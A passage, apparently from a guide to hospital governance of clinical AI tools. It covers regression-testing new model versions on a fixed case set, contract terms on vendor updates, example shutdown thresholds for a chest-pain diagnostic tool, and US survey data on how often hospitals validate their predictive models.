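The hospital should keep a fixed set of past cases with known diagnoses and run every new version on it before any doctor sees the output. In an invented example, the set contains 300 time-critical cases. The old version flags 270 and the new one 264, because the new version catches nine that the old one missed but misses 15 that the old one caught. McNemar's test gives (15 − 9)² / 24 = 1.5, which is not significant. This does not show that the new version is safe, because sensitivity fell by two percentage points, with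 a 95% interval from about five points lost to one point gained. If the hospital had decided beforehand to accept a loss of no more than three points, it could not accept this version without testing more cases. Doctors should also read the 15 new misses, since 15 missed dissections would be worse than 15 cases of unstable angina that the doctors would have recognised anyway.

The hospital should also repeat the bias audit on the new version, then run a short silent trial to check whether it works with the live record system. The hospital should replace some of the fixed test cases each year as treatments and diagnostic tests change, and should not give the cases to the vendor, who might train the model on them.

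A hospital cannot properly test or monitor a model if the vendor replaces it without warning. The contract should require notice, a version number with every answer, and continued access to the old version until the hospital has finished its tests. The EU's AI Act offers only partial protection. It treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider can therefore keep some updates out of this category by planning them in advance, and the FDA offers device makers a similar option in the United States. However, a planned update can still make the tool worse at a particular hospital.

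### Rules for switching the tool off

The hospital should write its rules for stopping before release, when nobody yet depends on the tool. Both live studies did this in some form. AMIE's supervisors had their four reasons to end a chat. In Kenya an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial, and the researchers had to report any serious event to it within 48 hours. For the chest-pain tool, the rules might be:

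| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The list may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Switch off the same day and review the case |
| Six or more missed time-critical cases in a month | Switch off for new patients until doctors have read every miss |
| The version number changes without notice | Switch off until the new version has passed the fixed test |
| The tool shows one patient's details in another's list | Switch off and begin the privacy breach procedure |
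| The tool fails to answer for more than 5% of patients in a day | Warn staff and call the vendor |

The thresholds are invented, and each hospital would have to set its own. Someone on duty at night must have the authority to act on the thresholds without waiting for a committee. Switching the tool off is also risky if doctors have grown used to the list, and a hospital that cannot do so safely is relying on the tool more than the evidence justifies. The department should therefore practise working without it.

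### How many hospitals do this

Many American hospitals have used predictive models without testing them on their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Wealthier hospitals and those that built their own models were more likely to test. Federal figures from the 2024 survey were higher, at about four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias.

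These surveys cover predictive models of all kinds, including sepsis warnings, and provide little information about language models in particular. They also rely on hospitals' own reports, so a hospital that ran a tool on 50 old records and one that followed 5,000 patients can both report that they tested it.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has so far relied on voluntary guidance, published in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. Under the guidance, hospitals should set up a body to govern AI, tell patients when AI affects their care, protect their data, train staff and check tools for bias. They should also monitor tools after release, more closely when the tools influence clinical decisions, and report safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them. The two organisations planned to follow the guidance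 with a voluntary certification programme.
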